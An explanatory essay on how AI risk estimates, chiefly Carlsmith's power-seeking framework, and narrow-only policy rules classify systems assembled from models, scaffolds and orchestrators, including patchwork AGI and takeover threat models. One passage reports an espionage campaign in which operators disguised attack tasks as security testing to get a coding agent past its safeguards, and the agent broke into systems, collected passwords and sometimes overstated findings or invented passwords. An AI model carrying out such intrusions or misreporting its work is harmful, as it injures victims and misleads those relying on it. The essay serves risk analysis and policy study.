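# How AI risk estimates classify systems assembled from narrow parts

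## Risk estimates, narrow-only rules and systems built from parts

Some estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) cover only systems that plan, pursue goals and understand power. Many AI products have none of these properties on their own, but engineers can join them to other software to make a system that has all of them. How the estimates classify such assembled systems matters for policy because several proposals would permit limited AI tools and forbid general, autonomous systems, and the case for these proposals rests partly on how much of the estimated risk they would remove.

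A language model that writes business plans might answer a request with a page of steps, such as registering a company, renting a server, ordering stock and buying advertising. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses nearly this example and places the model outside the class of systems its estimate covers, as long as the model does not write the plan to further an objective of its own. A short program could then ask the model for the next step, carry it out through a web browser and a payment account, paste the result into the next request, and repeat. The model is unchanged, but the model and the program together make and execute plans in pursuit of an objective, which is close to Carlsmith's wording for the systems he does worry about.

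Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls these APS systems, after three properties. Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Each definition has further clauses, and some bear directly on systems with many parts.

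### Estimates, rules and the covered share

A catastrophic risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to a bad outcome, usually by some date. Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe in which AI systems that seek power in unintended ways permanently disempower humanity. He put it at about 5% by 2070, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He says there are other ways to worry about AI, so his estimate does not cover all AI risk.

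Other estimates leave the kind of system open. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The question specifies an outcome but not a type of AI or a date, so respondents may have pictured different things, such as a single enormous model, many inexpensive programs, or a terrorist using a good chemistry tool.

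Estimates also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk from 2025 to 2030, with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses given as examples of a catastrophic outcome. For 18 of the 24, they put the probability of such an outcome above 10% under business as usual. These estimates aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 10%, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than the end of human control. Small changes in a question's wording can also greatly change a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites surveys in which the median date differed by more than 69 years between a question about the full automation of labour and one about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person.

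A narrow-only rule is a policy that permits narrow tools and forbids or tightly restricts general agents. In the best-known proposal of roughly this kind, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) wants to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than human, autonomous and general-purpose all at once, while leaving most other AI alone. His proposal is looser than a strict narrow-only rule because it would allow a general system of modest ability. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Keep The Future Human, endorses composite systems that are both highly general and highly capable only as a whole, with no component close to artificial general intelligence, provided that humans keep strict control of the whole system.

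Lawmakers could instead regulate systems by their agency or capabilities. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on a system's measured level of agency, by analogy with emission standards. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill to ban superintelligence, defined by what it can do. According to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban's scope would therefore depend heavily on what counts as a "system".

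The covered share is the fraction of an estimated risk that a narrow-only rule would remove. For example, if the rule would lower an estimate from 10% to 4% (invented figures), the covered share would be 60%. The share depends on both the definition behind the estimate and the one in the rule, which different people wrote for different purposes.

The business-plan loop shows what happens when the estimate and the rule classify a system differently. If the estimate includes the loop as an APS system but the rule is applied to each component separately, the loop is treated as only a text generator and some ordinary code. The estimate then includes risk from such loops that the rule doesn't reduce, so the covered share falls. If the estimate includes only single, self-contained agents but the rule also forbids loops, the rule prevents something outside the estimate. That may be well worth doing,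 but it doesn't count as a reduction in the estimated risk. A careless reader would be misled most when the estimate and the rule both leave out loops, because the covered share can be near 100% while people keep building them.

Carlsmith's label, the actual hazard and the legal status of a system such as the loop can each change without the others changing. For instance, a model that only writes plans falls outside his definition, but it could still cause harm if a person followed a terrible plan.

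### Tools, agents and services since 2012

The distinction between tools and agents became a standing topic in AI safety in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a charity that worked on AI risk for neglecting it. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that both kinds of program first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, whereas an agent executes A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He found it reassuring that programmers can nearly always separate calculation from execution, since they can then leave execution out. But the same separation lets anyone add execution later. In the comments under the post, a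 system administrator described routinely giving scripts the power to act with as little human input as possible once they answered a question reliably.

Gwern Branwen turned that observation into a general argument in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic argument is that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the speed of the process, and a competitor who removes the human wins. Branwen also argues that a program able to choose its own data, experiments and computations will learn better than one that takes what it is given, and that an agent can always imitate a tool by declining to act. Branwen admits that this last point assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting does not help. The essay makes a good case that there is pressure towards agents, but it does not show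 that this pressure always prevails. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the change, which is the purpose of a narrow-only rule.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI had to take the form of an agent. He pictured general capability as a large collection of AI services, such as translation, design and the development of further services, with agents as one class of product among many. He thought this arrangement would be safer. Because some of these services coordinate others, it is unclear whether a large enough collection run by a coordinating service should still be classified as a set of tools.

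Language models made the question practical. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 agentic systems. The earliest were deployed at the start of 2023, and about half in the second half of 2024. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents in more depth, and 24 of them had appeared or gained major agentic features during 2024 and 2025. Both indexes cover products available around a cutoff date, so they miss any that developers had already withdrawn, which tilts the count towards recent releases. The trend is still hardly in doubt, since more than twice as many papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Most of the indexed agents are built like the business-plan example, as Casper and colleagues observe that today's agents are generally a model plus the software around it.

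### The vocabulary of assembled systems

A narrow tool does one kind of task and returns an output without acting on it. A general agent pursues objectives across many kinds of task by choosing and carrying out actions. Researchers have no agreed definition of "agent", and Staufer and colleagues decline to add one, but their inclusion criteria make the term more concrete. A product had to do most of its work without continuous user input, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer and a choice of tools, and handle loosely specified tasks.

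"Narrow" is the more ambiguous word, because it can mean that a system covers few subjects or that it takes no actions. A model that only writes plans takes no actions, but it may be able to plan anything from opening a bakery to staging a coup. It behaves like a tool but has the knowledge of a much more general system. Aguirre's scheme avoids this ambiguity by treating capability, generality and autonomy as separate dimensions. A rule restricted to "narrow" systems would have to specify which of these it limits.

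A scaffold is ordinary software that surrounds a model, feeds it prompts, stores memory, calls tools and runs the model repeatedly. Usage varies. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), for example, uses "harness" for the whole apparatus and reserves "scaffolding" for its parts. The distinction between a model and a system is more settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access.

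Scaffolds matter because a large language model keeps no state between calls, so persistence has to come from outside it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent at time $t$ by its model parameters, $\theta_t$, and its scaffold, $\Sigma_t$. The agent's behaviour depends on both, so two agents with identical $\theta_t$ can act quite differently, and a safety test of the bare model may miss the difference. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises researchers on these grounds for inferring what an agent would do from its underlying model's answers to hypothetical questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats prompts, tools and environment, as well as the model, as things that developers must make safe.

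A composed system, which engineers often call "compound AI", joins several models or tools so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, sort the components into models, which predict or generate; algorithms, which coordinate; and tools, such as databases and code interpreters. They describe several common layouts. A router sends each request to a suitable model. A cascade starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one if the answer scores badly. A verifier checks an output and triggers another attempt if it fails the check.

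An orchestrator is the component that decides what the other components do and in what order. It may be a few lines of code or a powerful language model. The difference matters because a language model can invent a sequence of steps that no programmer foresaw. An integrated agent is a general agent that, unlike a loose network, has its planning and world knowledge mainly in one trained model. It can still have a scaffold. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which suggests that most current products are closer to integrated agents than to loose networks.

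### Five test systems

Five simple designs make it possible to try each definition on the same cases. All of them could help to run an online shop.

- The plan-writing model alone receives a request and returns a plan as text. It has no tools and no memory between requests, and nothing happens unless a person acts on what it wrote.
- The tool-using loop puts the same model inside a program that asks for a next step, carries it out with a browser and a payment account, and reports the result back to the model. The program repeats this until the model declares the goal reached or a limit stops it.
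- The fixed pipeline passes data through several narrow predictors, say one for demand, one for prices and one for fraud, in an order that a programmer wrote in advance. Ordinary code acts on the final output, for example by ordering stock, and no component sets a goal or changes the sequence.
- The orchestrated network gives a goal to an orchestrator, here a language model, which divides it into subtasks and hands them to specialists in search, coding or negotiation. The orchestrator reads what comes back and decides what to do next, so no specialist needs to know the whole plan.
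- The human-directed pipeline uses similar specialists, but a person chooses the goal, picks the steps and decides what to do with each output. The software never starts a new step by itself.

The plan-writing model and the loop have the same parameters, so any difference in their classification must come from the scaffold. The orchestrated network and the human-directed pipeline can use the same specialists and differ only in whether software or a person makes the decisions. The fixed pipeline is also hard to classify, because it acts on the world without a planner. The human-directed pipeline can stop being human-directed in practice. Branwen points out that people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, and a shopkeeper who approves every suggested step without reading it has left the decisions to the software.

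## Where one system ends: components, networks and people

Anyone classifying the online shop's software as a narrow tool or a general agent must first decide how much of it to classify. The smallest unit is a set of weights, the file of numbers that training produces. A copy is one running instance of the weights, and a provider may run thousands at once. A deployed product is what a company sells or operates, typically a model with its scaffold. The largest unit is a network of products, perhaps from several companies, that pass work to one another.

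A rule that classifies weights can't distinguish the plan-writing model from the tool-using loop. A rule that classifies running copies can't either, because each copy in the loop still only turns one piece of text into another. Only a rule that classifies the whole product can distinguish the two designs, because the product includes the loop's scaffold.

Even a rule about products can miss the orchestrated network. If one company sells the whole network, the product is a general agent. But if one vendor sells the orchestrator and three others sell the search, coding and negotiation services, an inspector who examines each product separately will find three narrow tools and an orchestrator that can do very little alone.

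| Test system | Weights or one copy | Deployed product | Network of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-writing model alone | Not an agent | Not an agent | Depends on what acts on its plans |
| Tool-using loop | Not an agent | General agent | General agent |
| Fixed pipeline | Not an agent | Acts, but chooses no goals or steps | Same, unless a planner joins it |
| Orchestrated network | Not an agent | Depends on who sells the parts | General agent |
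| Human-directed pipeline | Not an agent | Not an agent | Depends on whether the person is a part |

The answers for weights and copies assume that the model does not choose its words to further an objective of its own. Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may still be an agent. If the plan-writing model were an agent, the loop would contain an agent at every level.

Weights and copies share a column because defining a system by either one leads to the same answers here, but the number of systems can differ. For example, when an orchestrator hands work to nine copies of its own model, there is one set of weights, ten copies including the orchestrator, and one product.

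### Three rules for counting systems

The 2021 report behind the APS estimate has the most permissive rule of the three. Carlsmith writes that a system with advanced capability can consist of many smaller interacting systems, provided that together they almost fully automate the task. He also does not assume that the parts of a planner must themselves be planners, a clarification he makes partly in response to Drexler's picture of AI services. The report has no test for how closely the parts must be integrated, so in principle one system could include every AI service that trades with another. In practice, the requirements for planning and strategic awareness limit what counts as one system, since a collection of unrelated services is unlikely to meet them.

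He also counts the total damage and loss of human power across all power-seeking systems. Splitting one large agent into twenty smaller ones would therefore not remove it from the estimate, as long as each one still qualified.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus that has drawn about 1,800 forecasters, sets a much stricter rule. Its criteria, as copied into the researcher Andy Matuschak's notes on AI timelines, require "a single unified software system" that can pass several tests a typical college-educated person would find easy. The tests include SAT problems, a video game and Winograd schema questions, which check whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. "Unified" means integrated enough that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during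 the game. According to the criteria, this requirement is mainly meant to exclude systems "cobbled together" from separate parts that each specialise in one kind of test, rather than to demand introspection. A companion question about a stronger form of general AI has the same requirement.

The loop would probably pass, because it applies one model to many problems. The fixed pipeline would fail. The orchestrated network is harder to classify, because it could meet one half of the clause and fail the other. A language model acting as orchestrator could readily explain an exam answer that a specialist had produced, so the network would look integrated from outside, but it might still be the kind of assembly that the provision rules out.

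Under the clause, a composed system with a dedicated component for each test could pass them all and leave the Anthony question unresolved, so the forecasts on that question don't estimate when software of any kind will first pass the tests. In October 2025 the estimate was 17 October 2027. By June 2026 Metaculus showed 23 June 2028, and a Metaculus listing from later in 2026 gave 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. The question remained open throughout. The Metaculus date can be read as a late estimate of when composed systems will reach this level, though how late is hard to say.

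In a 2025 essay in the series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", Carlsmith proposes a simpler way to count. He defines a "single AI" as one copy of a set of weights, so two copies are two AIs. He suspects that this will have counterintuitive results. For example, a single conversation with the model Claude might involve several copies of the weights, yet it feels like a conversation with one agent.

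He used to prefer a more complicated definition, which counted AI instances as one agent if they shared a causal history and worked towards the same impartially described outcomes. By that definition, an altruist's clones are all one agent, but an egoist's clones are rivals. Two friends with the same altruistic values are still two agents, because they lack the shared history.

Under the copy rule, an orchestrator and three copies working for it count as four AIs. Carlsmith also writes that if an agent is made out of more modular AI parts, his discussion still applies to the agent as a whole. These statements are compatible because the copy rule is for counting how many AIs would have to go wrong, while the remark about modules concerns what has to meet his conditions for a dangerous agent. The four AIs in an orchestrated network can therefore be assessed together as one agent against those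 conditions.

The number of AIs matters because anyone predicting a disaster that needs several AIs to misbehave has to explain why all of them are misaligned, meaning that their objectives cause them to behave in unintended ways. If the AIs act together, the prediction also requires an explanation of how and why they would coordinate. In a hypothetical case, three AIs each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a takeover would need all three to be. The probability that all three are misaligned is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if the chances are independent, but 10% if the three are copies that always share the same faults.

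Carlsmith thinks copies of the same weights are highly correlated in their alignment, and that models trained by different companies with similar techniques are plausibly somewhat correlated too. Counting a network as many small AIs therefore reduces the estimated risk by much less than the multiplication implies. The multiplication may also be the wrong calculation, because if the network is itself the agent, it could pursue a bad objective even if every component does its own narrow job as intended.

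### Patchwork AGI

A network of products might be the first thing to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis and argue that safety researchers have neglected it. In their scenario, each agent has some skills and tools, the agents pass every task to whichever of them does it best, and only the collective has general ability.

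Their example is a financial report. Agent A, an orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the market context to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. The network can do financial analysis, which by assumption none of the four agents could do alone.

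That assumption is the weak point of the example. Many current agents can search, read filings and run code without help, so agent A may use its three assistants because they are cheap or fast rather than because it lacks their skills. The paper's description of single models as patchy is also out of date. According to the paper, most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, while leading agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models improve in all areas, a patchwork becomes less likely to reach generality before any of them does.

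The economic half of the argument is stronger. Tomašev and colleagues say the strongest models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if strong models became much cheaper, specialised ones could still be slightly cheaper. Common standards for connecting agents, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let one agent find and use another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network's density to depend on how easily such agents replace human labour. If connecting them stays costly, the network stays sparse and general ability arrives later. If the cost falls to almost nothing, the network could grow faster than people build safeguards for it.

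This would be close to the composite system that Aguirre endorsed, except that nobody would have to control the whole. A company that deliberately assembled a general system from modules could add safeguards as it went. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a network that becomes general without anyone planning it. Skills might accumulate slowly, or someone might introduce a better orchestrator that suddenly uses the existing agents much more effectively. They think it could happen even without a central orchestrator, if agents borrow or buy skills from each other directly.

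Nobody would be testing the network as one system, so its arrival might go unnoticed. The main sign they propose is a group of agents routinely solving tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They suggest that monitors track the hardest tasks the best coalitions can manage and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. Monitors could also map which agents communicate with each other and look for stable, high-bandwidth clusters that act as persistent "intelligence cores". If generality comes by degrees, monitors would have to watch the trend as well as any threshold.

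The requirement that a network solve tasks no member can solve is easy to meet. Even the shop's fixed pipeline meets it, since none of its predictors can decide what stock to order. Whether a network counts as general therefore depends almost entirely on the breadth requirement, and the paper doesn't specify how much breadth is enough. A busy cluster on the map could be an emerging general system or a popular payment service. All of these signs concern what the network can do, so a network could show every one of them without pursuing any objective. It would then be general but not an APS system.

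### Whether a network has goals

A market can supply a city with food even though nobody has that as a goal. Millions of people buy and sell for their own reasons, and prices carry information between them. If a network of AI agents works like this, the network has no objectives of its own, so the argument that an agent will seek power because power helps it achieve its objectives doesn't apply to the network as a whole. It might still apply to some of the agents inside.

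Tomašev and colleagues leave room for this objection by describing two kinds of collective. Some AI agents might form group agents, such as fully automated firms, which act as coherent entities and may have aims that differ from their members'. Others might only interact in a market, each following its own incentives. In one passage they describe AGI itself as "a state of affairs" rather than an entity, which fits the market much better than the firm.

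The idea of a group agent comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who published *Group Agency* in 2011. List later set out three conditions for being an agent, which both people and organisations can meet. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which function as beliefs, and states that encode how it would like things to be, which function as goals. It must also be able to act on its environment to pursue those goals, guided by those beliefs.

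The orchestrated network seems to meet all three conditions. Its record of the specialists' reports represents the state of the shop, the instruction to the orchestrator encodes a goal, and the specialists act. It doesn't matter that the record is in a database and the goal is in a prompt, or that separate companies own them. The market doesn't meet the condition on goals, because prices represent something about the world but no state of the market encodes a preferred state of the world. A patchwork without an orchestrator would probably lack a goal too, unless its members agreed on a shared objective or one of them came to direct the rest.

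The fixed pipeline is harder to classify. A line of code that keeps stock above 200 units looks a little like a goal, and the demand predictor looks a little like a belief. By that reading, a thermostat's setting and temperature sensor make it an agent too. Carlsmith rules thermostats out because they do nothing close enough to planning with a model of the world. List's conditions therefore help decide whether a collection of parts forms one agent, but an agent can meet them without being an APS system.

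In borderline cases, List and Pettit prefer whichever description best helps people predict and intervene in what happens, even if a more basic description exists. By that standard, the orchestrated network is one agent if people can predict its next step better from "it is trying to increase sales" than from studying each component separately. Carlsmith uses a similar standard for planning, which requires only that a system come close enough to using a world model and objectives for people to predict its behavior in those terms. For a loose market of agents, people can usually predict more from the members' incentives and the rules of exchange than from any goal attributed to the whole.

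### People as parts of the system

Companies and governments already meet List's conditions, and many of them use AI. Carlsmith counts an agent as human if people are a central part of it, as they are in nations, corporations and parent-teacher organisations, but he adds that this doesn't necessarily make it harmless. In the 2025 essay, he likewise doesn't call something an "AI agent" if significant parts of it are human, though he doesn't define "significant".

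Tomašev and colleagues concede that including people could make patchwork AGI trivial, since a team of humans and machines can easily be general. But they would still count a system as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI collective sets the objectives, coordinates the work, and hires people only for narrow expert tasks or manual jobs.

The two approaches can classify the same shop differently. If the orchestrated network hires a warehouse worker to pack boxes, the business can't run without that worker, who is in one sense a very significant part. But the worker has no say over the network's goals or its next step. If the packing were enough to make the whole arrangement count as human, any AI agent could leave the category by hiring someone.

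Carlsmith separates human organisations from artificial ones because human organisations remain constrained by human abilities and guided by human values in ways that a fully non-human corporation would not be. This suggests a better reading, in which a person is significant to the extent that their abilities or values limit what the system does. One way to check is to imagine replacing the person with a program that always answers yes. If the shop would behave just as before, the human step is a formality and the human-directed pipeline is in effect an orchestrated network. If the shopkeeper often refuses a step or chooses another, the shopkeeper is directing the pipeline. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the human step is a formality, because the software may have learned to propose only what the shopkeeper will accept, in which case the shopkeeper still limits what the system does.

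Excluding human-directed systems keeps the concept of an AI agent clear, but it may leave out a quicker route to catastrophe. A machine with superhuman skill at hacking or persuasion does not need to plan or understand power if a person does so for it. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips concludes that it should turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In a modified version, the AI is just as skilled but has no strategic sense. An ambitious person supplies the plan, guides the system when judgement is needed, hides it from the authorities and expands its use as their power grows. Almost everyone else ends up as powerless as in the original example. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, already divided the work this way, with people providing all of the strategy.

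One objection is that this merely moves the agency elsewhere. The person and the machine together have advanced capability, plan, and understand power, so the combination is effectively an APS system and Carlsmith's argument still applies. The best reply accepts that description but denies that it settles what to do. Police, courts and access controls can restrain a person who misuses a tool, but they are much less useful against a machine that forms its own plans. People who direct machines also leave traces, such as messages and payments, that planning inside a model would not. A drawback of the reply is that it also gives a reason to think human-directed systems less dangerous, because a person can supervise only so many systems, while autonomous systems have no such limit.

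The other main dispute is about timing. Autonomous agents may well be worse in the long run, but skill could arrive before agency, which would make a human-directed catastrophe possible first. This argument was more persuasive when models could write impressive text and do little else. Companies now sell agents that plan and act over many steps, so the gap between skill and agency looks short, at least for ordinary planning.

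This may be the familiar problem of dangerous technology in the wrong hands, but it would be unusually severe, because one AI system can help with many kinds of attack and, unlike a nuclear weapon, costs almost nothing to copy. Aligning autonomous agents would not by itself prevent misuse, since a system that faithfully does what its operator wants is no protection against a bad operator. It is less clear that such a disaster would be existential, because a dictator's rule might end. Calling it existential requires assuming that a ruler could use future AI to make that rule permanent, and Stuxnet does little to support that assumption.

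### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an espionage campaign that falls between the orchestrated network and the human-directed pipeline. By its account, a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, a coding agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided the attack into small tasks, which they passed off as legitimate security testing. Claude then did much of the reconnaissance, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

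Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, such as approving the move from reconnaissance to active attack and choosing which data to take. It made these estimates without a good view of what the operators discussed or checked outside its service. The operators probably had a fair amount to check, because Claude sometimes overstated its findings and invented passwords.

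The campaign was an AI system with a little human help if we classify it by who did most of the work. But people set its objectives, and if that is the criterion, they were in charge and the campaign does not meet even the weaker definition of patchwork AGI. Under the 2025 essay's wording, the operators who picked the victims and authorised the attack were surely significant parts of the operation, so the operation as a whole was not an AI agent.

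The framework can also be considered as a system separate from its operators. Between their approvals, it had a goal, chose its own steps and carried them out with tools, as the orchestrated network does. A narrow-only rule for deployed systems could therefore have forbidden the framework, even though people directed the campaign. But preventing the framework would not have reduced the risk that Carlsmith estimates, which comes from AI seeking power in unintended ways, because this AI was largely doing what its operators intended.

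## When planning and strategic awareness belong to the whole system

The software in the espionage campaign chose and carried out its own steps between approvals, although the language model inside it only turned text into more text. The software would have to meet three conditions to count as an APS system, and a composed system can meet all three even if no single component does.

Carlsmith's first condition is advanced capability. A system can meet it without matching people at everything, and Carlsmith set the threshold low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening on their own. The second condition, agentic planning, requires a system to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The third, strategic awareness, requires that model to represent the effects of having power.

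Advanced capability depends only on a system's results, not on how its parts are arranged. But planning and strategic awareness concern how the system chooses what to do, so they depend on which parts pass information to which others.

### What counts as planning

Carlsmith's standard example of planning is a person travelling from New York to San Francisco. The traveller has a model of the world in which buying a ticket leads to a seat on a plane, compares possible actions by their expected outcomes, chooses one that ends in San Francisco, and carries it out. Much human behaviour doesn't involve this kind of planning, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which is closer to a reflex.

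The definition requires a world model, which rules out thermostats, and an objective, which rules out a robot that moves at random. Execution is the loosest requirement because the definition doesn't specify any range of actions. A system that only answers questions can therefore be a planner if it chooses its answers based on the effects it expects them to have.

The definition also does not require many things that people associate with agents. The system's objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant. It need not contain an explicit formula for them, maximise expected utility, learn while it runs or modify itself. It may plan only some of the time, only after someone gives it a task, or only to choose a single action. Its plans may be about how to divide up its own computation. A shop loop that waits for an instruction, works on it for an hour and then stops could therefore be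 an agentic planner.

Carlsmith allows that a system can plan even if none of its parts do, which fits his view that all complex thought consists of many much simpler steps. Finding simple rules inside a system therefore doesn't show that the whole system fails to plan.

Carlsmith's clearest examples of systems that plan come from games. MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns a model of chess, Go, shogi or an Atari game and uses it to plan its moves, so it counts as planning. The Go program AlphaGo also counts, and it is made of parts. Its neural networks suggest moves and evaluate positions, and ordinary search code uses their output to explore what could happen next. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, is an unclear case. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods, but it might do so from well-trained habits, without representing the long-term consequences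 of its actions. Doing well at a task that people plan for is therefore weak evidence that a system plans. Carlsmith thinks predictions of the form "humans use this ability for that task, so AI will need it too" have a poor record.

Merely generating a plan doesn't meet the test, which depends on how the system selects its output. A novelist can write a workable bank robbery without trying to rob a bank. Similarly, Carlsmith observes in the 2025 essay that a language model may write a decent business plan without predicting the effects of its text and comparing them with the effects of other texts. Such a model hasn't chosen its words to make a profit, even though the plan describes steps towards one.

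This exclusion was safer for the models of 2021 than it is now. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, agree that a model trained only to imitate human text has no goals of its own, but they add that developers typically give it some through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model trained this way might choose its words partly for their effect on the reader. Carlsmith already allowed that a text predictor could plan internally while it writes, and that its outputs might not reveal this. Whether the plan-writing model is a planner therefore depends partly on its internal workings, and a reader can't tell from a page of its business advice.

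### A company executive made of modules

Carlsmith's main example of a modular planner automates the long-term planning that a company's chief executive does. One module predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. A second generates plans that the first predicts will earn a lot. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical. A fourth divides the plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems. The combined system plans in pursuit of raising earnings in a way the judges would accept, though no single module has that goal.

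With some invented numbers, suppose the generator proposes three plans. Buying the company's only rival would bring in $14 million, according to the earnings module, but the third module gives it only a 40% chance of approval by the judges. A second warehouse would bring in $9 million with a 96% chance of approval, and a smaller advertising budget would save $3 million with a 99% chance. If the company requires a 90% chance of approval, the system picks the warehouse. In symbols, it chooses

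$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P} \hat{E}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{J}(p) \ge 0.9$$

where $P$ is the set of proposed plans, $\hat{E}(p)$ is the predicted earnings from plan $p$, and $\hat{J}(p)$ is the predicted probability that the judges would approve it. The fourth module then turns the warehouse plan into tasks such as finding a site, signing a lease and hiring staff.

The profit objective is in the rule that compares the forecasts, not in either predictor. The earnings module forecasts both profits and losses. If a programmer replaced "max" with "min" in that rule, the same predictors would help the company lose as much money as the judges would tolerate. The rule might be an instruction to the generator or one line of the scaffold, so an inspector who tested each predictor thoroughly could still miss the system's goal.

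The system becomes a planner in two steps. Separately, the generator writes plans and the earnings module scores whatever it receives. The first step is to use the scores to choose a plan, so that the pair selects plans by their predicted consequences. If a board of directors then decides what to do with the chosen plan, the pair has only provided advice and hasn't executed anything. The second step is to send the chosen plan to the fourth module and the systems that carry out its tasks. The whole system then executes the plans it selects, so it meets every clause.

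Removing one module at a time shows which modules the classification depends on. Without the earnings module, the company would still carry out plans, but nothing would select them for their effect on earnings. The system would probably stop being a planner, unless the generator was a language model good enough to make its own forecasts. Without the generator, there would be nothing to score, but almost any replacement would do. Even a program that assembled plans at random could work with a good earnings module, given enough time. Without the fourth module, the plan would remain a document until a person or another program acted on it.

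The module that predicts the judges' verdict matters most for good behaviour, since without it the system would buy the rival. But removing it wouldn't change the classification, because the system would still plan. Carlsmith notes that people could do some of the subtasks, including oversight.

He also stresses that engineers deliberately designed the modules in this example to produce planning. He separately suggests that modules interacting in unanticipated ways could behave like an agent. The executive example does little to support that suggestion, because someone had to connect forecasts to choices and choices to actions. Still, an engineer might make these connections without thinking of the work as building an agent. The shop's fixed pipeline would plan, in the limited way that AlphaGo does, if someone ran it on fifty hypothetical orders every night and had it place the one with the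 highest forecast profit.

### Which component knows about power

AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the game board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also lack it because, as he understands them, they combine a route planner with short-term traffic predictions. A strategically aware system should be able to answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person can. It must also use the same knowledge to plan.

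He says that the modular executive has strategic awareness as well as planning, but whether it does depends on how good the earnings module is. A module fitted to past prices, sales and advertising would give an earnings estimate for a plan to buy the company's only supplier, but the estimate wouldn't reflect what control over the supplier would make possible. To rank such a plan correctly, a module would have to represent that control in some form. He presumably has the better module in mind, since a human executive could rank the plan.

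The third module is hard to classify. To predict that judges would condemn the purchase of a rival, it may need to model what a monopoly can do. Its predictions help select the plan, so under a literal reading of the definition, the system uses a model that represents power. But the module only rules plans out. If the earnings module didn't represent power as useful, the system would have no reason to seek it, and the argument for worrying about strategic awareness wouldn't apply.

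A composed system is strategically aware only if the relevant knowledge reaches the step that chooses between plans. Suppose the fraud predictor in the shop's fixed pipeline is a general language model that reads customers' messages. The model may contain a great deal of knowledge about coups and corporate takeovers, but it passes on only a fraud score between 0 and 1, and nothing in the pipeline makes plans. The pipeline therefore contains the knowledge without being strategically aware. If the same model instead orchestrates a network, the knowledge and the planning are in the same component.

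Many designs fall in between. A simple scheduling program could choose among options by querying a general language model about what each would lead to. The scheduler itself has no information about power, but the model's output can include a prediction that one option would make the shop hard to close down. Here the language model serves as the planner's world model. One way to test for this is to change only what the language model outputs about power and see whether the system chooses a different plan.

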